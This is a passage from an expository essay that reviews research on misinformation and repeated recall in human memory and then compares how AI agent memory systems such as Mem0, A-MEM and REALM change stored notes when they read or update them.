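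The 41% score is also below the 50% that students would have averaged by guessing if they had merely forgotten the sign. To score lower, students must have been choosing the sign they had read about. The score therefore shows that they used the suggestion, but not that they had lost any memory.

The timing of the misleading question also mattered. In an experiment with 648 students, 46% of the misled students chose correctly if they read the question straight after the slides, but only 31.5% did if they read it just before the test. Loftus and colleagues presumed that a weaker memory is easier to alter. However, students who read nothing about a sign were already choosing at chance after two days. By then, little memory of the sign was left to alter, so for many people the question probably filled a gap.

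### Replaced, hidden or never stored

Loftus proposed in 1975 that people build new information into their memory of an event, which alters what they have stored. This would be like editing a written note by replacing "stop" with "yield". But a person would also answer "yield" if they had kept both versions and found the newer one first, if they had never noticed the sign, or if they remembered it but gave the answer the researchers seemed to want.

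Loftus and colleagues tried to rule out the last two explanations. To check for compliance, they told 90 students after the usual test that one of the questions might have assumed a particular sign. They then asked which sign the students had seen and which the question had mentioned. Among the misled students who had chosen the wrong sign, only 12% now said they had seen one sign and read about the other. This is evidence against widespread compliance, but it is weaker than it looks because many people had apparently forgotten what the question said. Even among the misled students who had chosen the right sign, only 31% answered both parts correctly.

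To find out whether people had noticed the sign, the researchers gave another 90 students a diagram of the junction straight after the slides and asked them to fill in what they remembered. Forty-five per cent drew or named the correct sign. When the diagram included the car, which drew attention to where the sign had been, more than half did. Many students had clearly stored the sign, but a large minority might not have.

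According to the paper, whether misleading information alters the original memory or coexists with it "cannot be resolved with the present data". The original memory may be gone or only inaccessible, as with the rats that stopped freezing at a tone.

Other psychologists soon argued that both versions survive. Gamble (1999) recounts in *Effects of Instructions and Delay of Recall on Memory* that Bekerian and Bowers attributed the errors to a lack of suitable cues at the test. Christiaansen and Ochalek found that the effect disappeared when they warned people that the information they had read was false. A warning cannot bring back a memory that no longer exists, so this finding is some of the most direct evidence against overwriting.

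Later studies of warnings mostly agree, though they seldom show complete recovery. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, pooled studies in which people were warned about the misinformation only after reading it. On average, the warnings cut the effect to less than half its size. This fits the view that the original memory can be recovered better than the view that misinformation permanently alters it. The remaining effect could reflect permanent loss or a memory that a warning alone is not enough to retrieve.

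### A test without the suggested answer

McCloskey and Zaragoza argued in 1985 that the standard test could not measure memory loss. In their slides, a maintenance man steals a calculator from an office and hides it in his toolbox under a tool, such as a hammer. Some people then read that the tool was a screwdriver. In the standard test, they choose between the hammer and the screwdriver.

Misleading text can lower test scores without erasing anyone's memory, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 100 people see the hammer and read nothing misleading, and that 40 of them remember it at the test. The other 60 guess, and 30 guess correctly, which makes 70 correct answers. Another 100 people remember the slides equally well but have read about a screwdriver. Of the 60 who don't remember the hammer, 40 remember the screwdriver from the text and choose it, since they have no reason to doubt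 it. The remaining 20 guess, and 10 are right. Of the 40 who remember the hammer, five defer to the text and choose the screwdriver. This leaves 35 + 10 = 45 correct answers, 25 fewer than in the first group.

McCloskey and Zaragoza's solution, the modified test, offers a choice between the hammer and a new object, such as a wrench. The screwdriver is not an option, so people can't choose it, whether they believe they saw it or would defer to the text. If the misleading text has not affected memory, both groups should score 70. The last row of the table shows the case where the text has erased the hammer from the memories of ten people, who now believe they saw the screwdriver.

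| Group of 100 people | Correct on hammer or screwdriver | Correct on hammer or wrench |
|---|---|---|
| Not misled | 70 | 70 |
| Misled, no memories lost | 45 | 70 |
| Misled, ten memories lost | 35 | 65 |

Across six experiments with the modified test, people who had read neutral text chose correctly 75% of the time and misled people 72% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the standard test, similar material had produced a gap of about 35 percentage points. McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that misleading information has no effect on memory for the original event.

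This conclusion is too strong, partly because the modified test is not very sensitive. Half of those who lose the memory still guess correctly, so a loss of ten memories lowers the score by only five points. If everyone who does not remember the object guesses, the share who remember it, $m$, follows from the proportion of correct answers, $P$:

$$m = 2P - 1$$

Scores of 75% and 72% therefore correspond to 50% and 44% of people remembering the object. If that difference were real, about one memory in eight would have been lost. The experiments did not establish such a loss, but small differences on this test are not good evidence that no memories were lost.

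### Signs of a real loss

Belli (1989) used yes-or-no questions instead, asking separately, for example, whether people had seen a hammer and whether they had seen a wrench. People who have forgotten the hammer and accepted the suggested screwdriver will say no to both. Without the suggestion, they would sometimes have guessed yes, so they give fewer correct answers about the hammer and about as many more about the wrench. Belli found that accuracy fell more on the hammer than it rose on the wrench, so acceptance of the suggestion could not explain everything. Compliance still could, because someone who remembers the hammer but defers to the text gets the hammer wrong and does no better on the wrench.

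As Gamble describes, Lindsay (1990) removed the motive for compliance by telling people at the test that the narrative contained no correct answers to any of the questions. Anyone who remembered reading about the screwdriver therefore had a good reason not to report it. Lindsay presented the slides and the narrative close together for one group, so that they were easy to confuse, and two days apart for another, so that they were easy to distinguish. The first group still reported some details from the narrative as things they had seen. The second group largely avoided this mistake, but both groups recalled fewer of the original details when the narrative had contradicted them.

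The experiment thus distinguished source misattribution, in which people remember a detail but mistake its source, from a reduced ability to remember the original. An agent could misattribute a source if it merged an email from a rival foundry into its supplier note without recording who had sent it. The first foundry's emails would be unchanged, but a later reader of the note could not tell which statements came from them.

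Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994) later tested a harder case, recall of minor details 12 minutes after the event. In *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments*, 72 students saw slides of the office theft, read a narrative that was wrong about two of four objects and then took a recall test. The researchers warned them about the errors and asked them to write down everything they remembered from either source, so they did not have to choose between the two versions. The students recalled 37% of the objects that the narrative had contradicted and 47% of the others.

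Guessing might still have contributed to the gap, since students with nothing else to write may have been likelier to guess, and some brands and tools are easy to guess. Belli and colleagues checked this with 36 people who had never seen the objects. Their guesses would have been right 8% of the time for the neutral items and 3% for the misleading ones, which could account for about half of the ten-point gap. When the researchers left out the items most affected by guessing, along with two that people rarely recalled, the gap remained (37% against 49%). They had chosen these exclusions after seeing the data, so they ran three more experiments and concluded from all four that the impairment was real.

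According to the same paper, researchers have found impairment on the modified test mainly when the object was conspicuous and three to seven days passed between the event and the test. Some experiments under those conditions still found no impairment. Misled people who choose correctly on the modified test also take longer to answer, which suggests that the other version interferes even when the original memory survives. These results do not establish that misinformation overwrites the original memory. Belli and colleagues count a memory as impaired if misinformation has either altered its trace or made it less accessible, and researchers cannot distinguish the two with recall tests.

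There is little serious doubt about the size of the basic effect. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* pools 480 studies with 59,079 participants. On average, misled people scored 0.735 standard deviations below those who weren't misled, which is a substantial difference. But the results vary widely. The reported variance implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.83, which is larger than the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about one in five would be zero or negative.

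The meta-analysis also reports a larger effect in studies where people who were not misled remember the event better. This is easier to explain if some misled people had the right answer and lost it or gave it up. If the effect came only from people who had forgotten the event and accepted the suggestion, it should be smaller in those studies, because fewer people would have forgotten. The studies used different tests and materials, so the comparison cannot settle the matter. The meta-analysis attributes the effect to both changes in memory and strategies for answering the test.

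In *The misinformation effect* (2026), Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, including Loftus, tested memory for traffic signs again. People watched a car accident made in the video game Grand Theft Auto, then, in a second session, read statements from supposed fellow witnesses. As in 1978, misled people chose the correct sign less often. The effect shrank, but did not disappear, when the researchers offered four answers instead of two and had people bet points according to their confidence. Some of the original effect therefore came from people trying to give the expected answer.

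In the third experiment, people received the misleading version before the original event. Misinformation should still mislead them in this order if they report it simply because it is more active in memory, but not if it works by overwriting or blocking an earlier memory. Wiechert and colleagues found no misinformation effect on the two-choice test, which favours overwriting or blocking. They are cautious about this because the change of order could have affected the answers in other ways. The result also does not distinguish overwriting from blocking.

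### Recall before the misleading account

Witnesses usually describe an event, for example in an emergency call, before they encounter other versions of it. Giving that early account may make them more likely to repeat errors they hear later, even though recalling something generally helps people remember it. In an experiment reported in *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility* (Chan, Thomas and Bulevich, 2009), people watched an episode of a television thriller. Some then answered questions about its details while others played a computer game. Everyone next heard a summary containing errors, which might, for instance, mention chloroform when a terrorist had used a syringe on a flight attendant. On the final test, both younger and older adults were more likely to report the errors if they had answered the earlier questions. Psychologists call this effect retrieval-enhanced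 suggestibility.

This result is the closest in this literature to the idea that using a record exposes it to damage. Chan and colleagues offered two explanations, which may both be true. Recalling the original detail might make it unstable, so that the summary can interfere with it, as reconsolidation theory suggests. Or the questions might help people learn the summary, including its errors. The original memory could then be as strong as ever, but have to compete with a stronger memory of the summary.

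Chan and LaPaglia tested the first explanation in 2013, in *Impairing existing declarative memory in humans by disrupting reconsolidation*. Across six experiments, people who recalled a detail and then heard a contradictory one were worse at recognising the original, even when the memory was two days old. The impairment lasted at least a day. It appeared only if the misleading account came soon after recall and contradicted the specific detail. Reconsolidation theory predicts this limited period of vulnerability, which a general improvement in learning does not obviously explain.

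Chan and LaPaglia had asked people to judge statements about the original event as true or false. Rindal, DeFranco, Rich and Zaragoza (2016) revived the old dispute about test formats. They objected that a person who believes the false detail, chloroform, will reject the original one, a syringe, whether or not any memory of the syringe survives. They used the modified test instead and found no evidence that recall had made the original memory easier to damage. The modified test has low sensitivity, but their result means that the case for a labile memory depends heavily on true-or-false questions.

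Other findings favour the explanation that testing helps people learn the misleading account. *Paradoxical Effects of Testing* (2011) reports that early recall made people more suggestible even when the misinformation came a week later, long after any vulnerable period of a few hours should have ended. In *Testing potentiates new learning in the misinformation paradigm*, Gordon and Thomas (2013) found that people who had taken a test spent longer on the details in the account that the test had covered.

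Reduced interference between the two accounts may also help to explain this. Learning one version of a story normally makes it harder to learn a second, similar one, an effect known as proactive interference. A test between the two seems to reduce this interference by separating them. However, *Paradoxical Effects of Testing* found better learning of the misinformation even when there was little proactive interference, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

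Closer attention can also protect people from misleading accounts. In earlier experiments, people who read such an account slowly were more likely to notice that it contradicted what they had seen, and then resisted it. Noticing the mismatch helped preserve their original answer, which contrasts with the idea that a mismatch opens a memory to change. The effect may depend on whether people check the second account or try to learn it. When Chan's group warned people that the narrative might contain errors, those who had taken an early test became more accurate than those who had not.

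However, blatant errors do not reliably make people more wary. Loftus reported in 1979 that people rejected an obviously false detail and then resisted subtler ones. O'Donnell and Chan (2025) repeated the experiment in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, a registered report, meaning that reviewers assessed the plan before the researchers collected data. The replication confirmed neither finding, as Loftus (2025) acknowledges in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*.

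Several other studies have found that early recall protects people even when they aren't warned about misinformation. Gabbert and colleagues had witnesses to a filmed crime complete a detailed written interview soon afterwards, which made them less susceptible to misleading information later. Pansky and Tenenboim found protection after questions about exact details, but not after questions about the gist. LaPaglia and Chan, using similar materials for both tests, found that early recall made people more vulnerable to errors in a narrative but less vulnerable to errors slipped into questions. A narrative presents the wrong detail as part of the story, where someone looking for answers will find it, whereas a question about a passing car mentions the wrong sign only incidentally.

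These opposite results may explain why *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* found that testing people after the event made no significant overall difference to the size of the misinformation effect. An average can hide harm in some procedures and protection in others, so studies that compare people with and without an early test, using the same materials, are better evidence of what the test does.

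Early recall can also improve memory for details that nobody contradicts. In the 1978 experiments, students who answered questions that did not mention a sign remembered it somewhat better if they answered right after the slides rather than just before the test. The advantage was about 15 percentage points at delays of 20 minutes and one day, but it was not statistically significant across all the delays. *Paradoxical Effects of Testing* found more clearly that, after a week, people who had taken an early test remembered uncontradicted details better than those who had not. In the same experiments, early recall also made people more likely to report the false details.

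## Experiments in which people recall the same thing repeatedly

The misled witnesses got their wrong details from other people. An account can also change when someone repeats it without any outside information, and a mistake in one telling may carry over into the next. This would be retrieval-induced distortion, the closest human parallel to an agent that rewrites its own note.

### "The War of the Ghosts"

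Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, ran the classic experiments of this kind in the 1910s and described them in his book *Remembering* (1932). According to Wagoner's *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (2015), Bartlett had people read a Native American folk tale twice and write it down from memory about 15 minutes later, then again at longer and longer intervals, in one case ten years later. In the tale, two young men hunting seals meet a canoe full of warriors. One of the young men joins the warriors in a battle, decides that they are ghosts, and goes home. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

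The participants' versions became shorter and more conventional. Hunting seals turned into fishing, and by the second attempt more than half of the participants had changed the canoes to boats. People left out whatever made no sense to them or explained it, for example by treating the black thing as the dying man's breath. In some cases, a participant first wrote down the original detail and mentioned an interpretation of it only in conversation with Bartlett, then replaced the detail with the interpretation in later versions.

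Most of the distortion, however, was already there in the first version. Wagoner reports that the biggest changes came at the 15-minute attempt, which set the form and order of the later versions. In an agent's notes, these would count as first-writing errors. In a 1955 experiment with six sessions, Kay reread the original story to participants after each attempt so that they could hear their mistakes, but each new version still closely resembled the person's first one.

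That does not mean that errors last longer in memory than accurate details. In 1962 Johnson compared people's first and second versions of the same tale and found that details they had reproduced accurately the first time were more likely to survive than details they had altered. The accurate details may have been easier to remember.

For decades, researchers doubted whether Bartlett's results would replicate. In 1967, Gauld and Stephenson told people to write down only what they were sure of, and found few errors. But they had people recall the story immediately, and they did not count omissions or small substitutions such as boats for canoes. In 1998, Wynn and Logie had new students repeatedly recall events from their first days at university, and found little forgetting and very few errors. *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* (Bergman and Roediger, 1999) followed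 the original procedure more closely. Participants recalled the story after 15 minutes and after a week, and those the researchers could still reach recalled it again after six months. People remembered less over time and distorted a growing share of what they did remember. Strict instructions made a difference only at the first attempt.

This confirms what Bartlett saw, but it is weak evidence that recall was responsible. The memory was older at each recall, and people also forget stories they never retell. The material matters too, since few everyday events are as puzzling to the people who remember them as this tale was to readers in Cambridge. Ost and Costall (2002), in *Misremembering Bartlett*, argue that neither Bartlett's experiments nor his theory justify the conclusion that remembering is inherently unreliable. Bartlett also described cases of impressively accurate recall. One of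 his twenty participants remembered the story's proper names and still knew them ten years later.

Bartlett also passed the tale along chains of people, each of whom read the previous person's version and wrote it down from memory. In one chain the black thing became the man's soul, then his spirit, and finally disappeared from the story. *Bartlett revisited* (2014) compares the two methods and reports that a chain of people loses more of the original than one person who repeats it, and distorts more relative to what it keeps. A person who retells a story still has some memory of reading the original, whereas the next person in a chain has only the latest version. An agent that starts each session with only its own last note in context is in the same position as that next person.

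### Repetition as practice

In 1913, around the time Bartlett began his experiments, Ballard found that people who recalled poetry several times remembered more of it on later attempts. Wheeler and Roediger (1992), in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, showed that Ballard's and Bartlett's findings differ mainly because of the gaps between attempts. People tend to recall more each time when the gaps are short, even of "The War of the Ghosts", but they forget more than they recover when the gaps are long.

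One of their experiments varied the number of recalls but kept the delay the same, as the second of the four tests requires. People heard a story that named 60 objects and saw a picture of each one. Some then went home straight away, while others first tried to recall the objects once or three times. *The Power of Testing Memory* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006) reports that a week later, those who had not practised recalled 29% of the objects, those who had recalled them once got 39%, and those who had recalled them three times got 53%.

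Recalling something often protects the memory better than further study does, which psychologists call the testing effect, although the advantage may take a day or more to appear. In an experiment by Thompson, Wenger and Bartling, people who studied a list of 40 words four times could recall 50% of it after five minutes but only 22% after two days. People who studied the list once and then tried to recall it three times remembered less after five minutes, 28%, but could still recall 25% after two days.

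Trying to recall material helps people retain it only if they still remember some of it. In 1939 Spitzer tested 3,605 schoolchildren in Iowa on short articles about peanuts or bamboo. An early test nearly stopped them from forgetting, but a first test three weeks after the reading did not help because they had already forgotten most of what they were going to forget.

Most of these experiments count the correct items that people keep, but someone can keep every correct item and still add false ones. For example, after studying a list of related words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", people often recall "sleep", which was not on the list. According to Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011), correct recall of such lists tends to stay stable over repeated tests, while false recall tends to increase.

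### Objects on a grid

When people recall words or stories, it is hard to tell how far a memory has moved, or in which direction. Bridge and Paller (2012), in *Neural Correlates of Reactivation and Retrieval-Induced Distortion*, avoided this problem by testing memory for locations, where errors can be measured in centimetres. Twelve people learned where each of 180 drawings of objects belonged on a computer screen with a grid. They worked in blocks of 20 objects, dragging each object to where they thought it went and then seeing the correct location, until they had placed it within 3.9 cm of the right spot twice in a row. Fifteen minutes after the last block, they placed every object once more without being shown the correct location. They placed 70% of the objects within 3.9 cm.

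The next day, Bridge and Paller divided the objects into three groups that each participant had remembered equally well on the first day:

- *Active retrieval* (120 objects): the object appeared in the centre of the screen, and the participant dragged it to its remembered location.
- *Covert retrieval* (30 objects): the object appeared, but vanished before the participant could move it. The participant had probably begun to recall the location.
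- *No retrieval* (30 objects): the object did not appear.

Participants received no feedback. On the third day, they placed all 180 objects again. Bridge and Paller could then compare the final placement of each actively recalled object with its true location and with the spot the participant had chosen the day before.

| Actively recalled objects on day 3 | From the true location | From the day-2 placement |
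|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 4.92 cm | 3.59 cm |
| Share placed within 2 cm | About 30% | Over 50% |

Participants put 69% of these objects closer to the day-2 placement than to the true location. Their accuracy on day 2 did not seem to matter. The average error that day was 4.68 cm for objects that later showed the distortion and 4.90 cm for those that did not, a difference well within chance.

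On the third day, participants placed these same actively recalled objects closer to their true locations than the objects they had not seen on the second day. Covertly recalled objects fell in between and did not differ reliably from either group. Recall therefore appeared to both improve and distort memory. Both effects are possible because the memory of a location keeps fading if nobody recalls it. An attempt at recall can fix the memory near a spot that is slightly wrong but more accurate than it would have been without recall. A file does not fade when an agent leaves it alone, so rewriting it brings no comparable benefit.

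The evidence that recall improved accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it distorted memory. Bridge and Paller chose which objects people would recall and balanced the groups beforehand, so they could attribute the difference in accuracy to recall. They had no such comparison for the distortion because participants hadn't placed the other objects on day 2. Without those placements, Bridge and Paller couldn't measure how closely two placements agree when the first doesn't influence the second.

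They might agree quite closely. Suppose that by the second day a person's memory of a location has settled at a slightly wrong point, and that recalling it changes nothing. Let $a^2$ be the variance of this settled error across objects, and $b^2$ the variance of the random slip that a person makes in each placement. If the errors and slips are independent, the average squared distances in each direction are

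$$\text{day 3 to true location} = a^2 + b^2, \qquad \text{day 3 to day 2} = 2b^2$$

The final placement is then closer on average to the previous placement than to the correct location whenever $a$ is larger than $b$. A stable but inaccurate memory would produce this result even if retrieval did not distort it.

The size of the errors gives this explanation some support. The average error for actively recalled objects was 4.73 cm on day 2. If people had started from their day-2 placements on day 3 and added a new error of 3.59 cm in a random direction, the average error should have grown to roughly 5.9 cm. It grew to only 4.92 cm, so people were not simply copying their last answer. Both placements probably drew on the same underlying memory, although the day-2 attempt could still have pulled the day-3 placement towards it.

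Bridge and Paller accept that people may have forgotten the true location before the second day, in which case recall gave them practice at a wrong one. They also recorded electrical activity from the scalp on the second day. Activity between 0.4 and 0.7 seconds after an object appeared was stronger when the person then placed it accurately. Activity between 0.7 and 1 second was stronger for objects that the person put near the same spot the next day. Bridge and Paller interpret the later signal as the brain storing the location the person had just recalled. But it might equally reflect a memory that was already firm, whether right or wrong.

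With only twelve participants, the brain recordings are suggestive at best. The tendency to return to the day-2 placement is better supported, since each person contributed data on 120 objects and the effect was large, but its cause remains uncertain. Planting an error, for instance by misinforming people about where they had put an object, could help identify the cause, but it would turn the study into another experiment on misinformation. The distances also can't show whether the original memory is gone. Bridge and Paller leave open whether recall altered it or created a second memory that was easier to retrieve.

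### Where the errors come from

Vivid recall may leave people more open to errors. In *Neural mechanisms of reactivation-induced updating that enhance and distort memory* (St Jacques, Olm and Schacter, 2013), people toured a museum and later looked at photographs of stops on their tour while in a brain scanner. After these reminders, they saw a photograph from a different tour. They also rated how strongly they relived the experience. In a later test, they had to say which photographs showed stops they had visited. The scans showed a link between the quality of the reliving and both true and false memories. This fits the idea that a single act of recall can both strengthen a memory and add something false to it. But the researchers supplied the false information, as they do in studies of witnesses, so the experiment does not show that people distort a memory by recalling it on their own.

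When nobody supplies a false detail, people may take one from their general knowledge. Zoellner, Heinen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toaster in the Bathroom*, studied this with virtual rooms in which some objects were in their expected places and others were not. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people who forgot where they had seen an out-of-place object tended to put it where such things usually belong, for example moving a toaster from the bathroom to the kitchen rather than to an unrelated room. This happened more with objects they had only passed than with objects they had needed for a task. Bartlett's participants did something similar when they replaced seal hunting with fishing.

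In the 2025 experiment, 60 men explored the rooms, and half of them took the stress hormone cortisol before recalling what they had seen. Zoellner and colleagues expected the hormone to make people rely more on general knowledge, but it did not. In a brain area that helps to recognise objects, out-of-place objects produced activity patterns more like those for their properly placed counterparts if people had needed the objects for their task. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, which found that people relied less on general knowledge for those objects. The behavioural finding is easier to interpret. It suggests that errors of recall lean towards what is typical, so errors in repeated retellings would tend in the same direction. It does not show that the errors build up, because testing that would require people to recall the same objects several times.

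### Memories of 11 September 2001

Laboratory studies rarely last longer than a few months, but Hirst, Phelps and colleagues (2015) followed people for a decade in *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack*. Between 17 and 21 September 2001, they began asking people across the United States how they had learned of the September 11 attacks, where they had been, what they had been doing and how they had felt. They repeated the questions in August of 2002, 2004 and 2011, and 202 people answered all four surveys.

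After 11 months, 63% of the answers matched those from the first survey. The figure was about 56% in 2004 and 60% in 2011, so nearly all the change happened in the first year. People remained confident, with average ratings above four out of five, but after ten years more confident people were no more consistent than the others.

Once an answer had changed, people were more likely to repeat the new version than to return to the old one. One participant first reported making breakfast in the kitchen when news of the attacks came. A year later, the participant remembered folding laundry in a dorm room, and in both later surveys remembered ironing there. Another had originally learned of them from a television programme, but in all three later surveys remembered a girl coming into the room with the news. Of the answers in 2011 that differed from the original, 43% repeated a discrepancy from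 2004.

This resembles the story of the dog and the birthday cake. But as with the objects on the grid, a settled false memory would produce the same pattern even if retelling had no effect. Many of the errors may have come from confusing different moments of the same day. Someone who was in the office when the news came and on the street an hour later could mix up the two once and then keep remembering the wrong one.

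The hypothesis also predicts that people who tell their story more often will change it more, but Hirst and colleagues found no sign of this. People who said they had talked more about the attacks were no more or less consistent in their answers. Hirst and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which taking such a survey more times did not seem to affect people's consistency. Neither finding is conclusive, because people can discuss an attack without describing where they were when they heard about it, and nobody recorded those conversations. But both count against the idea that each use damages a memory further.

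Memories of the public facts developed differently. In the first survey, 90% of people knew where President Bush had been during the attacks, but by August 2002 only 60% did. Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11* then came out, with a long and much-discussed shot of Bush just after an aide had told him the news. In the 2004 survey, 85% knew where he had been, and seven years later 83% still did. Accuracy rose more among people who had seen the film (from 59% to 90%) than among those who had not (from 62% to 80%). The participant who remembered ironing had no similar way to check that memory, because the only record of that morning was the first survey, which stayed in the researchers' files.

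## Which agent memory systems change what they read

Researchers can only infer from later recall whether remembering has changed a human memory. With an AI agent, the developer decides what happens when the agent reads its notes, and the code or documentation usually shows that decision. Most published systems do not rewrite a note just because the agent has read it. Some record that the note was read, many edit old notes when new information arrives, and a few write new text after the agent has used its notes for a task.

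### Reading that leaves the notes alone

In the simplest design, a search copies relevant notes into the context window without changing the stored notes. Suppose the supplier agent needs to find out who at the foundry can offer a discount. The system converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the notes with the most similar embeddings. The agent may paraphrase the note about Dana badly in its answer, but the stored note keeps its wording no matter how often the agent retrieves it.

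*Is Agent Memory a Database?* (Orogat, 2026) compares five kinds of database and five families of agent memory system, and finds that retrieval is read-only in all of them. Retrieval can be read-only even in a system that edits its notes heavily at other times. The system described in *A-MEM* (2025) revises old notes whenever a new one arrives, but according to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), its search only compares embeddings and follows links between notes. The search does not call a language model, so it could not paraphrase a note.

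The view command in Anthropic's memory tool also leaves files unchanged. Orogat says that ChatGPT and Claude still present outdated facts as current, and that the coding assistants Cursor and Claude Code lose earlier decisions as their context grows. Neither problem is evidence that these assistants change stored notes by reading them. Outdated facts suggest too little updating, and the lost decisions may have dropped out of the context window.

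### Reading that changes ranking or links

A system can also track how often the agent uses a note without changing its text. In Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of human behaviour by Park and colleagues, the characters rank their memories by importance, relevance and recency. According to Orogat, retrieving a memory updates its recency. If the supplier agent worked this way and looked up Dana's discount every morning, that note would stay near the top of its results while an equally relevant note about another foundry moved down.

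Mem0, a company that provides memory storage for agents, offers a feature of this kind. According to Mem0's *Memory Decay*, the system multiplies each note's relevance score by a factor that depends on when and how often searches have returned it. The factor is about 1.5 for a note the agent has just retrieved and about 0.3 for one it has not retrieved for many months. Each search adds an entry to the access history of each note it returns, and the system keeps the last 20 entries. The feature is off by default. Customers who turn it on and later switch it off get the old ranking back immediately, because the notes themselves have not changed.

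Such a system can still mislead an agent. The highest factor is five times the lowest, so a note from this morning can outrank one that has gone unused for a long time but matches the question four times as well. Suppose the store holds both the full note about the January floods and a later summary, "Often late". If the agent's searches keep returning only the summary, the full note becomes harder to find, although its text is intact.

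*MEMOIR* (2026) separates changes in ranking from changes in text. After each answer, the system credits the notes that contributed to it and updates the links between them. It rewrites text only in a separate "sleep" phase, when a language model may replace a group of notes with a merged version. The merged version must be short enough and pass two checks, and the system rejects it if a verdict is unclear. REALM, a system by Song and colleagues, also changes the links between notes after each answer.

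### New information that triggers edits

Other systems change old notes when new information arrives. *Mem0* (2025), by Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, describes one such system. A language model extracts the facts worth keeping from each new pair of messages, typically one from the user and the assistant's reply, using a summary of the conversation and the ten previous messages as background. For each fact, the system fetches the ten most similar notes. The model then adds the fact as a new note, updates an existing note, deletes a note that the fact contradicts, or does nothing.

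Suppose the foundry note reads "Two of nine deliveries late, both in January, when floods closed the road", and an email then reports that a delivery in April was late because a furnace broke. The system fetches the note because it concerns the same subject. The model might update it to "Three of ten deliveries late, in January and April", which drops the floods even though the email did not mention them. The note would have stayed the same if the agent had only looked up the foundry's record.

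In this design, the number of edits to a note therefore depends on how much similar information arrives, not on how often the agent reads the note. When a supplier is busy, though, the agent tends to receive more information about it and also to read its note more often.

A-MEM also edits old notes when new ones arrive, but it leaves their main text alone. Song and colleagues explain that the system finds the existing notes most similar to a new one, and a language model decides which to link and then revises their keywords, tags and descriptions of context. A poor revision could mislead an agent that relies on the description, but the note would still contain the original text.

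In April 2026, Mem0 stopped editing and deleting notes and began only adding them. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the system keeps both facts. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) says that overwrites "sometimes erased key information from the original fact" and that deletions sometimes removed information that would have been relevant later. According to *Platform*, Mem0's guide for existing customers, only adding notes is now the default, but the system does not reprocess older notes. Any details that earlier overwrites removed are therefore still missing.

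After the redesign, Mem0's score rose from 71.4 to 92.5 on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about ten long conversations, and from 67.8 to 94.4 on LongMemEval, which tests memory across many sessions. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from no longer overwriting memories, because the company also improved the search and began storing what the agent had said. The largest gain, 51.8 points, was on questions about the agent's own statements, which the old version had often ignored. The gain was 14.1 points on questions about facts that had changed, where overwriting matters most directly.

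Keeping every version also leaves the agent with more versions to reconcile. On BEAM, a benchmark with much longer histories, the new system scored about 36 out of 100 on resolving contradictions at the smaller of two sizes and 33 at the larger. Mem0 gives no scores for the old system on this benchmark, so the change may not be the reason for the low scores.

### Use followed by new text

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025) comes closer to the supplier agent's morning routine. A language model works through a series of problems with a sheet of advice in its context. After each problem, a further call to the model produces the next version of the sheet:

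$$M_{i+1} = \mathrm{Cur}(M_i, x_i, y_i)$$

Here $M_i$ is the current sheet, $x_i$ is the problem, $y_i$ is the attempted solution and $\mathrm{Cur}$ is the step that rewrites the sheet. Because each version builds on the previous one, a detail the model omits once stays missing unless another problem brings it up again. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents that keep condensing their experience into notes can end up doing worse than agents without notes.

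Even here, reading alone does not cause the rewrite. The model has also attempted a problem and may have learned something worth recording. To isolate the effect of reading, a researcher could have the model consult the sheet while solving problems it has already mastered and see whether the advice still changes.

In *Use and Disuse* (2026), the agent gradually loses detail by design. Whenever it consolidates its context (condenses the text into a shorter form), it processes its earlier summaries again along with everything new. It is instructed to retell old narrative "one grain coarser" each time, first dropping individual steps and then folding outcomes into the task they served. But it must carry forward every identifying detail of facts it has classed as knowledge. The agent would therefore preserve the January floods if it had first recorded them as a fact about the foundry, but could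 gradually lose them if it had recorded them as part of a story. How often it had used them would make no difference, since each consolidation covers the whole context.

*HiMem* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores notes alongside the conversations they came from, which it divides into episodes and never edits. When the notes don't contain enough to answer a question but the episodes do, the system adds the missing information to the notes.

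| System | What triggers a change | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 search, default settings | Nothing | Nothing |
| Generative Agents | Retrieving a memory | Its recency, which affects ranking |
| Mem0 with Memory Decay | Retrieving a note | Its access history, which affects ranking |
| REALM, after retrieval | Answering a question | Links between the retrieved notes |
| Mem0 as published in 2025 | New messages | Text of similar notes |
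| A-MEM | A new note | Descriptions, keywords and tags of similar notes |
| Mem0 since April 2026 | New messages | New notes only |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Attempting a problem | The sheet of advice |
| HiMem | A question that the notes cannot answer but the episodes can | Notes, which the system adds, updates or deletes |

### Systems that borrow the word "reconsolidation"

Both REALM and HiMem use the term "memory reconsolidation" for what happens after retrieval, but they do very different things. REALM, which appeared in September 2026, stores notes as points in a network. Each link between two notes has a weight that represents how strong or certain the connection is. After the agent answers a question, a language model examines the notes it retrieved, up to ten of them, and decides which links to add, strengthen or weaken. It also gives its confidence in each decision, $c$, as a number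 from 0 to 1. The new weight is

$$w \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}(w + \eta c,\; w_{\min},\; 1)$$

where clip keeps the result between a minimum weight, $w_{\min}$, and 1. The value of $\eta$ depends on the decision. It is 0.8 for a new link, $1 - w$ for strengthening a link and $-(w - w_{\min})$ for weakening one.

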